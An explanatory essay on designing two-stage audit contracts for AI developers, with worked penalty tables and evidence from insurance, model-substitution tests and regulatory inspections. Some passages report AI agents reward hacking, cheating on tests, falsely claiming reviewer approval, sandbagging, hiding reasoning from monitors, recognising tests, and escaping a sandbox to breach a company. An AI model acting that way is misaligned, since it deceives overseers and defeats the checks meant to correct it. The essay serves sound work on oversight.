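| Largest penalty the client can collect | Flagged deliveries audited | Clean deliveries audited | All careful deliveries audited | The same, if the client ignores the signal |
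|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 0% | 2.5% | 13% |
| 500 | 51% | 0% | 5% | 27% |
| 253 | 100% | 0% | 10% | 53% |
| 200 | 100% | 30% | 37% | 67% |
| 150 | 100% | 77% | 79% | 89% |
| 133 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the penalty is below 133, no amount of auditing is enough. The audit bill rises steeply once the penalty falls below 253, so a somewhat larger deposit is worth negotiating for. A larger deposit also benefits careful developers. With a penalty of 200, the client audits so many more deliveries that a careful developer wrongly fails in 1.8% of deliveries instead of 0.5%.

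A client with several suppliers may have fewer auditors than flagged deliveries. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies a related problem, where several agents ask for a share of a good and the client can check only a few of their claims. In the best scheme, the client audits a random selection of the agents whose claims exceed a cutoff. The equivalent for a hospital group with one audit team is to choose at random which flagged deliveries to audit.

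The group can make such a draw with one random number between 0 and 1. If it wants to audit one of three suppliers, with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, it audits the first when the number is below 0.2, the second when it is between 0.2 and 0.5, and the third otherwise. Fallah and Jordan extend this method to several inspectors, so that each supplier faces the intended chance of inspection and no two inspectors visit the same supplier.

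Even with a large penalty, the client has a good reason to audit some clean deliveries. In the earlier example, a developer that tunes its system to the 300 old images instead of doing the safety work saves 80 and is flagged no more often than a careful one. If the client audits only flagged deliveries, the penalty needed to deter tuning is 1,067. With a penalty of 500, the client can deter it by auditing all flagged deliveries and 13% of clean ones. The client then audits about 21% of careful deliveries, four times the rate the table gives for plain carelessness at that penalty.

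The client should wait until deliveries arrive before choosing at random which clean ones to audit, so that the developer cannot know in advance which ones to prepare. The penalty for failing an audit should be the same whether or not the delivery was flagged, because a smaller penalty after a clean signal would reward the developer for gaming the test.

Bonuses can reduce the number of random audits. The economists Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that, under very general conditions, a tax authority should audit some income reports at random and reward taxpayers whose reports prove truthful. Their theorem covers hidden income, not hidden safety work, but rewards can help here too. Suppose the hospital group can collect a penalty of only 200 and pays a bonus of 100 when a clean delivery passes a random audit. It then needs to audit 14% of clean deliveries instead of 30%. It can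 lower the basic fee by the average value of the bonus, so a developer that cares only about its average pay costs no more to hire.

The bonus breaks the reduction-only rule. It also gives the client another reason to skip an audit, since skipping saves both the auditor's fee and the bonus. But it doesn't encourage the developer to seek a flag, and careful developers will mind random audits less because they will usually pass and receive the bonus.

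## Testing whether the cheap signal is informative enough

The savings in the running example depend on a cheap test that flags half of careless deliveries and only a tenth of careful ones. In a real contract, these two rates may be much closer together, and the client doesn't know them when drafting it. But the client can estimate them before signing and work out whether auditing on suspicion would work better than auditing at random.

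### Measuring the two flag rates

The client needs some deliveries it knows are careful and some it knows are careless. Careless ones are harder to find because no developer labels them. The hospital group could ask its developer for versions of the system from before the scanner tests, or pay a specialist to plant faults in a copy. Groups that use similar systems could also pool their past audit results. The client then takes these steps.

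1. Run the cheap test on both kinds of delivery and record how often it flags each.
2. Have an auditor examine the flagged deliveries, and record what share of each kind was flagged and also failed.
3. Subtract the careful share from the careless share, and divide the cost of care by the difference. This gives the smallest penalty that deters carelessness when the client audits only flagged deliveries.
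4. Compare that with the largest penalty the client could collect. If the client can't collect enough, work out how many clean deliveries it must audit as well.
5. Compare the total audit rate with the rate for purely random audits, which need no cheap test.

Small samples give only rough estimates of how often the test flags each kind of delivery. If it flags 10 of 20 careless deliveries and 4 of 40 careful ones, the usual 95% confidence intervals allow a true rate as low as 27% for careless deliveries and as high as 24% for careful ones. For the contract to work at those rates, the penalty would have to be about 486 instead of 253. With ten times as many deliveries of each kind and the same shares flagged, the intervals would be narrower and a penalty of about 297 would be enough.

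AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, did something similar with a monitor that looks for cheating in its evaluations of AI models. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases the monitor missed by running it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. The true miss rate may be higher than this estimate, because the cases people find by hand are probably easier to detect. Planted faults have the same weakness, since they cover only the kinds of carelessness the client thought of.

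### What a weak signal costs

Suppose the hospital group's test flags only 15% of careless deliveries and still flags 10% of careful ones. A careless developer is then flagged and fails the audit 12% of the time, and a careful one 0.5% of the time. The penalty must be at least 100 ÷ 0.115, or about 870.

If the group can collect only 253, it must audit every flagged delivery and 44% of the clean ones, or 50% of careful deliveries overall. Random audits that ignored the test would need a rate of 53%, so the test saves three audits per hundred deliveries. When an audit costs 1,000, that saves about 30 per delivery, and the group should drop the test if running it costs more. The original test, with its 50% rate, saves about 427 per delivery.

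When the client can collect a large penalty, the flag's likelihood ratio, L, matters most. An audit of a flagged delivery then deters (0.8L − 0.05) ÷ 0.75 times as much as an audit of a randomly chosen one, which is 5.3 times as much when L is 5 and 1.5 times when L is 1.5. When the penalty is small, the number of careless deliveries the test flags matters more, because the client can't make up for the missed ones by raising the penalty.

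This affects where the client should set the threshold for a flag. The hospital group's draft clause calls for an audit after more than 12 errors on 300 images. Suppose a threshold of 20 errors would flag 1% of careful deliveries and 10% of careless ones, and a threshold of 8 would flag 30% and 90%. The last three columns show the share of careful deliveries the group must audit under three penalties.

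| Trigger for a flag | Careful deliveries flagged | Careless deliveries flagged | Penalty of 150 | Penalty of 253 | Penalty of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 errors | 1% | 10% | 88% | 48% | 0.6% |
| More than 12 errors | 10% | 50% | 79% | 10% | 1.3% |
| More than 8 errors | 30% | 90% | 28% | 17% | 2.1% |
| The weak test | 10% | 15% | 88% | 50% | 4.3% |
| No test, random audits | – | – | 89% | 53% | 6.7% |

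The 20-error threshold has the highest likelihood ratio, 10, and is the best choice at a penalty of 2,000, but at a penalty of 253 it is hardly better than no test. A client dealing with a small developer that has little to lose should set a low threshold and accept the false alarms.

### Why a better signal means fewer audits

The formula for audit frequency that Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné derive for a relative risk aversion of 1/2 leads to a similar conclusion by another route. I and J again stand for the information in the signal and the audit, and K for the audit's price. If the client audits a share M of deliveries, the part of its cost that depends on monitoring is

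1/(I + MJ) + KM.

The first term is what the client pays the developer for bearing risk, and it falls as total information, I + MJ, rises. The second term is the audit bill. The sum is lowest when I + MJ = √(J/K), which gives the earlier formula, M = (√(J/K) − I)/J.

The target √(J/K) doesn't depend on the first-stage signal, so any information the signal supplies reduces how much the client has to buy from auditors. With J = 4 and K = 1, the target is 2.

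| Information in the first-stage signal | Deliveries audited | Cost of risk and audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 0.875 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 12.5% | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0% | 0.50 |

A signal's information, I, falls quickly as the signal weakens. For a signal that is either flagged or clean, I equals the square of the change in the flag rate per unit of effort, divided by p(1 − p), where p is the flag rate. If a unit of effort changes the flag rate by 5 percentage points instead of 40 and p stays the same, I is 1/64 as large. A drop in I from 1 to 1/64 would mean the client had to audit 49.6% of deliveries instead of 25%, almost as many as with no signal.

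Here, unlike in the penalty calculation, the client saves because it can already tie some of the developer's pay to the signal. At this level of risk aversion, it gains nothing by auditing suspicious deliveries rather than others.

### When the aim is to catch faults

The share of deliveries with faults doesn't affect the deterrence calculation, but it largely determines whether an audit is worth buying for protection. Suppose 2% of deliveries contain a serious fault. Suppose also that the cheap test flags faulty deliveries at the running example's rate for careless ones, and sound deliveries at its rate for careful ones. Out of 1,000 deliveries, 20 are faulty. The test flags 10 of these and misses the other 10. It also flags 98 of the 980 sound deliveries, so only about 9% of flagged deliveries are faulty.

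The audit misses one fault in five, so auditing all 108 flagged deliveries finds 8 of the 10 faults among them. If each audit costs 50, the total is 5,400, or 675 per fault found, so the audits are worthwhile only if catching a fault prevents more than 675 in harm. The audits also fail about five sound systems, so a client should confirm a reported fault before paying for a repair or delaying a launch.

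Auditing the 892 deliveries that looked clean would find another 8 faults, at a cost of 5,575 each. Auditing only suspicious deliveries therefore makes sense when a fault does between 675 and 5,575 of harm. Below that range the client should not audit for protection at all, and above it the client should audit everything.

| Cheap test | Flags that are true | Faults that pass unflagged | Harm at which auditing flagged deliveries pays | Harm at which auditing clean ones also pays |
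|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 50% of faulty deliveries | 9% | 50% | 675 | 5,575 |
| Flags 15% of faulty deliveries | 3% | 85% | 2,104 | 3,305 |
| No test | – | – | 3,125 | 3,125 |

With a weak test, the range is very narrow, and the client might as well make the same audit decision for every delivery. At an audit price of 1,000, every threshold is twenty times higher. If the figures are in thousands of dollars, auditing a flagged delivery at that price is worthwhile only if a fault would do more than $13.5 million of harm.

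The 2% is invented, but there is some evidence that serious misbehaviour can be about that common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Severe overstatement of success occurred in around 2% of sessions, as did severe evasion of oversight. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. These are rates per session, so they are only weak evidence of how many delivered products have a serious fault.

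### Behavioural tests and public trackers

Most research on cheap AI tests is about whether they catch a misbehaving model. A client also needs to know whether the tests can distinguish a careful developer from a careless one, which is harder because both may build on the same model.

An automated behavioural test suite gives an AI system a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. The safety company Gray Swan runs such suites on new models and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, or satisfying a task's scoring rule by cheating. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still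 using.

Cheating rates varied widely between models in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two newer Google models cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which makes the scores harder to inflate. The tracker is also independent, whereas most public safety data comes from developers' own evaluations, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) points out.

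A client can use the tracker to choose a model, and can look closer if a developer switches to one with a much worse score. But the tracker is a poor first-stage signal of a particular developer's care. Two companies that build X-ray software on the same model get the same score even if one tested every scanner and the other tested none, so the likelihood ratio in that comparison is exactly 1.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on ordinary tasks predicts worse behavior. InternetUA cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. A high score is therefore a reasonable cause for concern, but a low score offers limited reassurance because agents can behave differently in conditions the test leaves out.

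A suite that tests one agent at a time could find no problem with a system that misbehaves as soon as a client runs it in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports an example from experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

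Models may also cheat on the test itself. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 records of their work. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. They cheated by looking up published solutions or reading the answers from the test's files. A strict warning reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more after being warned. If the hospital group uses a pass mark as its cheap signal, it should check how the system reached the mark before treating the delivery as clean.

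Fixed suites are also limited because their attacks are written in advance, while real attackers adapt. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes a public platform where people tried to make AI agents break their rules. They succeeded with every agent and produced 60,000 violations, about one for every 25 chats. If every product fails a test, the result doesn't help an auditor choose which ones to audit, and the same is true if every product passes.

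### Classifiers that read logs

A client that already uses an AI system can have software flag anything suspicious in the system's outputs and logs. This is cheap and covers actual use instead of a staged test. *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a report by OpenTools, describes a study in which AI reviewers caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs. They also caught 71% to 81% of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), although all the sandbagging examples were synthetic. The reviewers raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so only about 40% of their flags were correct.

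That share would fall where misbehaviour is rarer. Suppose 2% of 8,600 sessions involve serious misbehaviour, and a classifier catches 98% of those while flagging 10% of honest sessions. It would produce about 169 true flags and 843 false ones. This can still be good value when the second stage is a person reading one transcript for a few minutes, but not when each flag triggers an AAL-2 audit. For an audit that expensive, the client should set the trigger on a rate, such as flags in more than 12% of a month's sessions, rather than on a single flag.

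Detection rates on known examples may also be too high. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts, while two earlier reviews of logs from the same benchmark had found it in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts, respectively. The models and settings differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much the earlier reviewers missed. But NIST, the US standards agency behind the 0.3% figure, had people confirm every case its tool found and still warned that the tool could have missed others. Checking flagged cases removes false alarms but doesn't find missed cases, which are usually the bigger problem for deterrence.

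### Incident reports

An incident report is strong evidence. If another hospital reports that the X-ray system ranked a collapsed lung as routine, most clients would readily call in an auditor. But most careless developers have no reported incident in a given year. Like the 20-error threshold in the earlier table, incident reports raise few false alarms but catch few careless developers, so they work as a trigger only alongside a large penalty or random audits. They also tend to arrive after someone has been harmed.

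*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the evaluator METR, collects examples in which AI agents went beyond their instructions or deceived their users. The agent did both in 25 of the incidents, and in 5 it took steps that might have fooled a user who looked more closely. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. This is encouraging, but the collection can only contain incidents that somebody noticed, so it would omit any agent that had successfully erased its traces.

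A client that relies on incident reports should also ask how the developer monitors for incidents. A developer that never checks its logs has nothing to report even if incidents occurred, so a year without reported incidents means more when the developer can describe its monitoring.

### Tests for a substituted model

The best figures for a cheap signal come from the narrower problem of checking whether a provider runs the AI model it charges for. This matters for safety because an audit of one model is poor evidence about another. Customers normally see only the final answers, and *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes the processing behind them as unobservable and unverifiable to users.

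Early results were discouraging. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several ways to detect quantised models, which are copies that a provider stores at lower numerical precision to save money. Classifiers designed to identify a model from its writing scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although earlier work had reached about 98% at telling unrelated models apart. Benchmark scores also barely differed, with one large model scoring 78.2% on a general-knowledge test and its quantised copy 77.8%. A statistical comparison of outputs worked better for large models, but when only 20% of the answers came from the copy, it detected the substitution about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, so the test result gives a client no information about whether the provider substituted the copy.

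Tests published in 2026 do much better. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on how models choose at random. When repeatedly asked to pick a number or a colour, different models favour different answers. The client asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with a stored record from the genuine model. For the four models in the cost study, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. Each check cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

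*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) applies the same idea to providers that replace only some of the answers. When a substitute model supplied 30% of them, the test detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. This average covers only pairs of models that the method could separate well enough beforehand. The likelihood ratio is about 50, ten times that of the hospital group's test on old images.

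Even with a signal this good, the client probably still needs an audit, because honest providers can trigger a flag too. Miao and colleagues changed only the settings of genuine models, for example by adding a neutral instruction or asking for answers in lower case. Minor changes made the test flag one of Anthropic's models up to 31% of the time, and moderate changes made it flag a DeepSeek model at least 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model and flagged 14 of the pairs, because the providers ran the model differently.

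A flag reliably means that something has changed, but the client needs a closer look to find out whether the change is harmless. This suits a two-stage contract, because the client can run the test every week for pennies and pay for an examination of the provider's records only after a flag. The client should also require the provider to announce changes in settings, which would remove many of the false alarms. However, a provider that recognises the test questions could avoid a flag by sending only those questions to the genuine model.

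Cai and colleagues also considered stronger evidence that needs the provider's help. Log-probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each word is, reveal small changes to the model much better than text does, but many providers withhold them. Trusted hardware can prove which model ran. In their trial, it reduced total output by less than 3% when the system was busy and about 15% when it handled a single request. A client with enough bargaining power could require either in the contract and might then need few audits for substitution. Neither would show whether the developer had tested the genuine model on every scanner.

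### Models that recognise tests

Flag rates measured today may not hold for next year's systems. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

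Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to a summary of AISI's findings in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models can solve harder problems without written reasoning and are better at leaving things out of it when told to. The institute tested this under explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI also expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.

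Models are also getting better at recognising tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that when a model notices a test, it may give the answers its evaluators expect instead of behaving as it would in daily use.

A two-stage contract is at risk if a careless developer's system can look clean. The flag rate for careful deliveries might stay at 10% while the rate for careless ones falls from 50% towards 15%. The client would see nothing unusual, but its penalty of 253 would no longer deter carelessness. A client that buys systems built on general-purpose models should therefore measure both rates again whenever the underlying model changes, using test cases as close to its real work as possible. A simple image classifier that writes no reasoning and can't recognise a test doesn't raise this problem.

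### Blind spots that the signal and the audit share

The running example assumes that the flag and the audit result are independent once the developer's behaviour is known. That assumption fails when the cheap test and the audit miss the same things. If neither the hospital group's old images nor the auditor's new ones include a rare scanner, no amount of auditing will reveal that the developer never tested it.

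Average rates can hide this. Suppose a careless developer can take either of two equally cheap shortcuts, one obvious and one well hidden, and past cases are split evenly between them.

| Shortcut | Flagged | Fails the audit | Flagged and fails | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 80% | 100% | 80% | 126 |
| Hidden | 20% | 60% | 12% | 870 |
| Average of past cases | 50% | 80% | 46% | 220 |

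The averages match the running example, but a developer that knows both shortcuts will take the one that is harder to see. The client therefore has to set the penalty high enough to deter that shortcut, which requires 870. A client that measured only the combined rate would wrongly conclude that it could lower the penalty from 253 to 220.

Shared blind spots also make good results less reassuring. In this example, a careless delivery gets a clean signal and then passes a random audit 16% of the time, compared with 10% if the two stages were independent.

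The problem is likely to grow as AI systems do more of the checking. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR (2026) investigated, and had so many long transcripts to review (over a thousand) that it had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable". If a client's log classifier and its auditor's log reader run on similar models, they will probably miss similar things, and the audit will add much less than its price suggests.

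AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, treats audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents as parts of one system of oversight. It seems right to treat the stages of a two-stage contract the same way, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test can pass both the cheap check and the auditor's tests.

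The best protection against faults that both stages miss is to base the stages on different kinds of evidence. A short test on images pairs well with an inspection of the developer's records, but poorly with a longer test on similar images. A developer that tuned its system to old images would still have no scanner tests in its records. The client can check for overlap during its trial by planting several different faults and recording which ones the cheap test and the audit each catch. If both miss a fault, the tests need to change, because raising the penalty won't help.

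### Rare and severe faults

These difficulties are all greatest for rare but very harmful faults. Suppose the X-ray system fails badly on one image in 1,000. A test on 300 images has a 26% chance of including at least one such failure. One extra error would rarely push the count above 12, so the test would flag this system about as often as a sound one.

The client can't easily measure the problem either. A run of 300 images without a serious failure is consistent with a failure rate of 1%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the hospital group would need about 3,000 images without a serious failure, and more to establish an even lower rate.

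If the signal carries no information, the client has only the base rate of faults to go on. If one delivery in 1,000 is seriously faulty and an audit catches 80% of these, an audit that costs 50 is worth buying when the fault would do more than 62,500 of harm, whether or not the delivery was flagged. Waiting for a suspicious signal therefore makes little sense. A client that fears harm on that scale should audit every delivery, and one that doesn't should not audit for this purpose.

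Deterrence is more promising, because the client can look for signs of skipped work instead of signs of the fault. Suppose the developer must keep a log of each of its 20 scanner tests, and the hospital group asks to see 3 of the logs, chosen at random after delivery. If a careful developer loses one log in 30, the group will find one missing about 10% of the time. A developer that skipped half the tests and didn't forge the logs would be caught about 90% of the time. This spot check costs almost nothing, and it works equally well however rare the faults those tests would have found. But a developer that skipped only one test would be caught just 15% of the time if no other logs were missing.

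## How much two-stage auditing has saved where it was measured

The hospital group's savings come from made-up figures. Researchers have used real data to estimate savings for car insurance, AI services, and inspections of factories and workplaces. None of these cases is a safety audit of an AI system, and most of the estimates come from past records, not from trying the policy.

### Car insurance claims

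Dionne and colleagues studied theft and collision claims at a large European car insurer. The average claim cost the company €1,284, an investigation cost €280, and an estimated 8% of claims were fraudulent.

To find a cheap signal, Dionne and colleagues took 857 files that claims handlers had sent to the company's investigators and about 1,000 others picked at random. The investigators had established or suspected fraud in 673 of the 857. Using a regression, the researchers identified 13 yes-or-no indicators that were more common in those 673 files than in the files of honest claims. The strongest was a warning from an expert, followed by a warning from an outside organisation and by falsified documents or duplicate bills, while late filing was much weaker.

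Dionne and colleagues ranked the 8,192 possible combinations of thirteen indicators by likelihood ratio and found that the cheapest cutoff was a ratio of about 3.2. At that ratio, a claim has a 22% chance of being fraudulent, and 22% of €1,284 is €280, so the investigation just covers its cost.

| Policy | All claims audited | Fraudulent claims audited | Honest claims audited | Yearly cost of fraud and audits per policyholder |
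|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 0% | 0% | €22.60 |
| Best cutoff | 9.23% | 67% | 4% | €13.21 |
| Audit everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | €61.60 |

On 500,000 claims, fraud would cost the company €51 million without audits. With the best cutoff, the company spends €13 million on audits and avoids paying €34 million in fraudulent claims, so it saves a net €21 million, or 41% of the cost of fraud. About 58% of the audits find fraud. The same number of random audits would also cost €13 million but recover less than €5 million, so auditing without the indicators would lose money.

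The 41% is probably too high in some respects. Dionne and colleagues assume investigators never make mistakes. If investigators caught only 80% of the fraud they examined, like the audit in the running example, the saving would fall to about €14 million, or 28%. If they also mistook 5% of the honest claims they examined for fraud, about 970 honest customers would be refused payment. The fraud labels are also uncertain, because they include suspected cases and come from investigators who could see many of the same warning signs. Dionne and colleagues also left out 55 of the randomly chosen files because those files contained some hint of fraud, which makes fraudulent and honest claims look easier to tell apart than they are.

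On the other hand, the calculation leaves out deterrence, which would add to the saving.

The best cutoff also depends on the customer. The insurer should audit 6.4% of claims from ordinary policyholders, whose fraud rate was 5.8%. For customers without damage cover, whose fraud rate was 10%, the published audit rate is 15.8%. The 15.8% figure is questionable because, combined with the published success rate, it implies that investigators would catch more frauds than there were. But it makes sense to audit the group with more fraud more often, and a client could likewise set a lower cutoff for a developer with a poor record.

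### Paying for better AI answers

Saig and colleagues' first experiment used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts for comparing a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The provider secretly chooses which of three OpenAI models to run. The client can see for free whether an answer is under 250 characters. It can pay $0.30 to have a person compare the answer with GPT-4 Turbo's, and it gains $2 from each answer that the person would prefer.

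| Model | Provider's cost per answer | Short answers | Preferred if short | Preferred if long | Average value to the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 cents | 21% | 22% | 5% | $0.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 cents | 10% | 39% | 44% | $0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 cents | 11% | 46% | 55% | $1.08 |

These models, from 2023 and 2024, are long out of date. But the calculation uses only their costs and the probabilities in the table, so the result would apply to any models with similar figures.

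GPT-4o costs the provider less than half a cent more than GPT-4o mini and is worth 20 cents more to the client, but the client can't get the provider to use it by tying payment to answer length. GPT-4o gives slightly more short answers than GPT-4o mini, so the client would have to pay more for short answers. The provider would then earn more by using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gives twice as many. Without audits, the client has to settle for GPT-4o mini and $0.88.

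In the best adaptive contract, the client audits only short answers and pays $0.47 for each one that the person prefers. It pays $0.03 for every long answer without checking it. The published probabilities confirm the result:

- The average payment is 0.11 × 0.46 × $0.47 + 0.89 × $0.03, or about $0.05.
- The average audit bill is 0.11 × $0.30, or about $0.03.
- The client keeps $1.08 − $0.05 − $0.03 = $1.00, which is 14% more than $0.88.

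Auditing every answer would leave the client with only about $0.76, because the comparisons cost more than the better model is worth.

The 14% is an uncertain estimate. Saig and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times, and the adaptive contract did better in about 90% of the samples, with gains of 1.5% to 21%. The $2 reward is also a rough guess at a retailer's profit margin. The gain is largest at a reward of about $3. It disappears when answers are worth too little to justify any audits and shrinks when they are worth so much that the client could afford to audit them all.

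The client may not need to consider the length of an answer at all. Suppose it audited a random 11% of answers and paid $0.40 for each audited answer that the person preferred. The provider would still choose GPT-4o. Payments would average about $0.02 and audits $0.03, leaving the client with $1.02, slightly more than under the adaptive contract. Saig and colleagues did not include random audits among the alternatives in this experiment. The client gains here because it audits few answers, whether or not they are short. Random audits do require the provider to trust that the draw is random, whereas anyone can check whether an answer is short.

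### Coding tests

The second experiment uses SWE-Bench, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs. The client wants the provider to run GPT-5, which fixed 65% of them and cost $140 to run. The provider is most tempted to substitute GPT-5 mini, which fixed 59.8% and cost $18. Both are now old models too. The client runs two tests on each delivery and can then pay for eight more. Saig and colleagues simulated the test results from each model's overall success rate, so no provider worked under such a contract.

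They found that as tests become more expensive, the client should switch from auditing deliveries that pass both first tests to auditing those that fail both, and finally to no audits. GPT-5 passes both first tests 42% of the time and fails both 12%, so auditing only the deliveries that fail both takes far fewer tests. The following table uses the published success rates to recalculate what the client would pay.

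| Price of one test | Deliveries to audit | What earns a payment | Payment | How often GPT-5 earns it | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $68 | Those that pass both tests | Passing all eight further tests | $16,100 | 1 in 74 | $216 |
| $68 to $427 | Those that fail both tests | Passing all eight further tests | $97,000 | 1 in 256 | $379 |
| Above $427 | None | Passing both tests | $1,890 | 42% | $797 |

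Under the middle contract, the provider would try to fail the first two tests, the same flaw as in the contract that paid 1,111 in the running example. Saig and colleagues also found that, at $125 per test, the client does best to run 3 tests first and keep 17 for the audit. With those numbers, the cheapest contract would pay about $6.8 million once in 35,000 deliveries.

If the client again refuses to pay more after a bad signal than after a good one, auditing the failures would cut the average payment by only about $8, which is less than the audits cost at any price in the middle range. The client should instead audit the deliveries that pass both tests if a test costs less than about $172, and otherwise not audit. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the best policy depends on the price of an audit, but weak evidence for auditing on suspicion.

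Saig and colleagues also tried correlating the test results and adding random errors to the probabilities. The best policy still audited after at most one value of the first signal. But the contract cost more when the tests were more correlated, because further tests gave the client less new information. A safety client has the same problem when its cheap test and its audit miss the same faults.

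### Inspections of factories and workplaces

Economists have also studied how government inspectors choose whom to check in real factories and workplaces. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to give a randomly chosen group of plants extra inspections. According to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, each of these plants got one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. That is about three visits a year, more than twice as many as other plants received.

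Pollution fell only slightly. The extra visits caught many more plants just over the legal limit, but no more of those polluting at five or ten times the limit, because the regulator was already visiting them. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, published by Microeconomic Insights, explains that the regulator penalised only the worst polluters. An average plant could have been inspected every day without being fined, so extra visits gave it little reason to cut pollution.

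Duflo and colleagues then used the results to estimate how plants respond to inspections in general. In their model, inspections of plants the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. The regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year and the suspected worst up to ten times. Its information was poor because it judged a plant's yearly pollution from a few visits of about half an hour, but even a rough signal can be valuable if the worst offenders stand out.

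In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*. For years, OSHA drew up lists of workplaces with high injury rates. When a local office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, software randomly chose which ones to inspect. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this random selection to estimate that each inspection of a workplace that already looked dangerous prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

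The analysis the researchers had planned in advance gave a weaker result. It found 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection over four years and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, according to Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the study. The larger estimate probably corrects for workplaces in the comparison group that OSHA inspected later. An inspection cost about $3,400, so OSHA paid roughly $1,400 per injury prevented on the larger estimate and $4,300 on the smaller one, both low costs for preventing a serious injury.

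OSHA could also have used a better signal. Johnson and colleagues calculate that it could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had chosen the workplaces where a visit was likely to help most. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. The gain was similar when they built the predictions from the lists for 2001 to 2006 and tested them on later years. A client therefore has reason to consider how much an audit could change as well as how suspicious a delivery looks. If the developer can't or won't repair a system, an audit may protect nobody unless the client is willing to stop using the system.

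The injuries fell because inspectors visited, rather than because employers feared a visit. Workplaces just above the cutoff for OSHA's main list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it, but Johnson and colleagues found that the ones above the cutoff that escaped inspection had no fewer injuries the following year. The list couldn't deter employers because they didn't know they were on it. OSHA told them only when an inspector arrived, and the cutoff changed almost every year. A two-stage contract avoids this problem by stating the trigger before the developer starts work.

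Deterrence matters much more in Texas, where the rules are public. The state scores each industrial plant on its own environmental record and the records of all plants with the same owner, and a bad score brings more inspections and larger penalties. *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages* (Leisten and Vreugdenhil, 2026) uses data on 7,379 plants to simulate a 10-point increase in the average chance of inspection. Among firms with several plants, harm from violations was 55% lower when the extra inspections targeted plants with bad records than when they were spread evenly, and 76% lower when they targeted owners with bad records.

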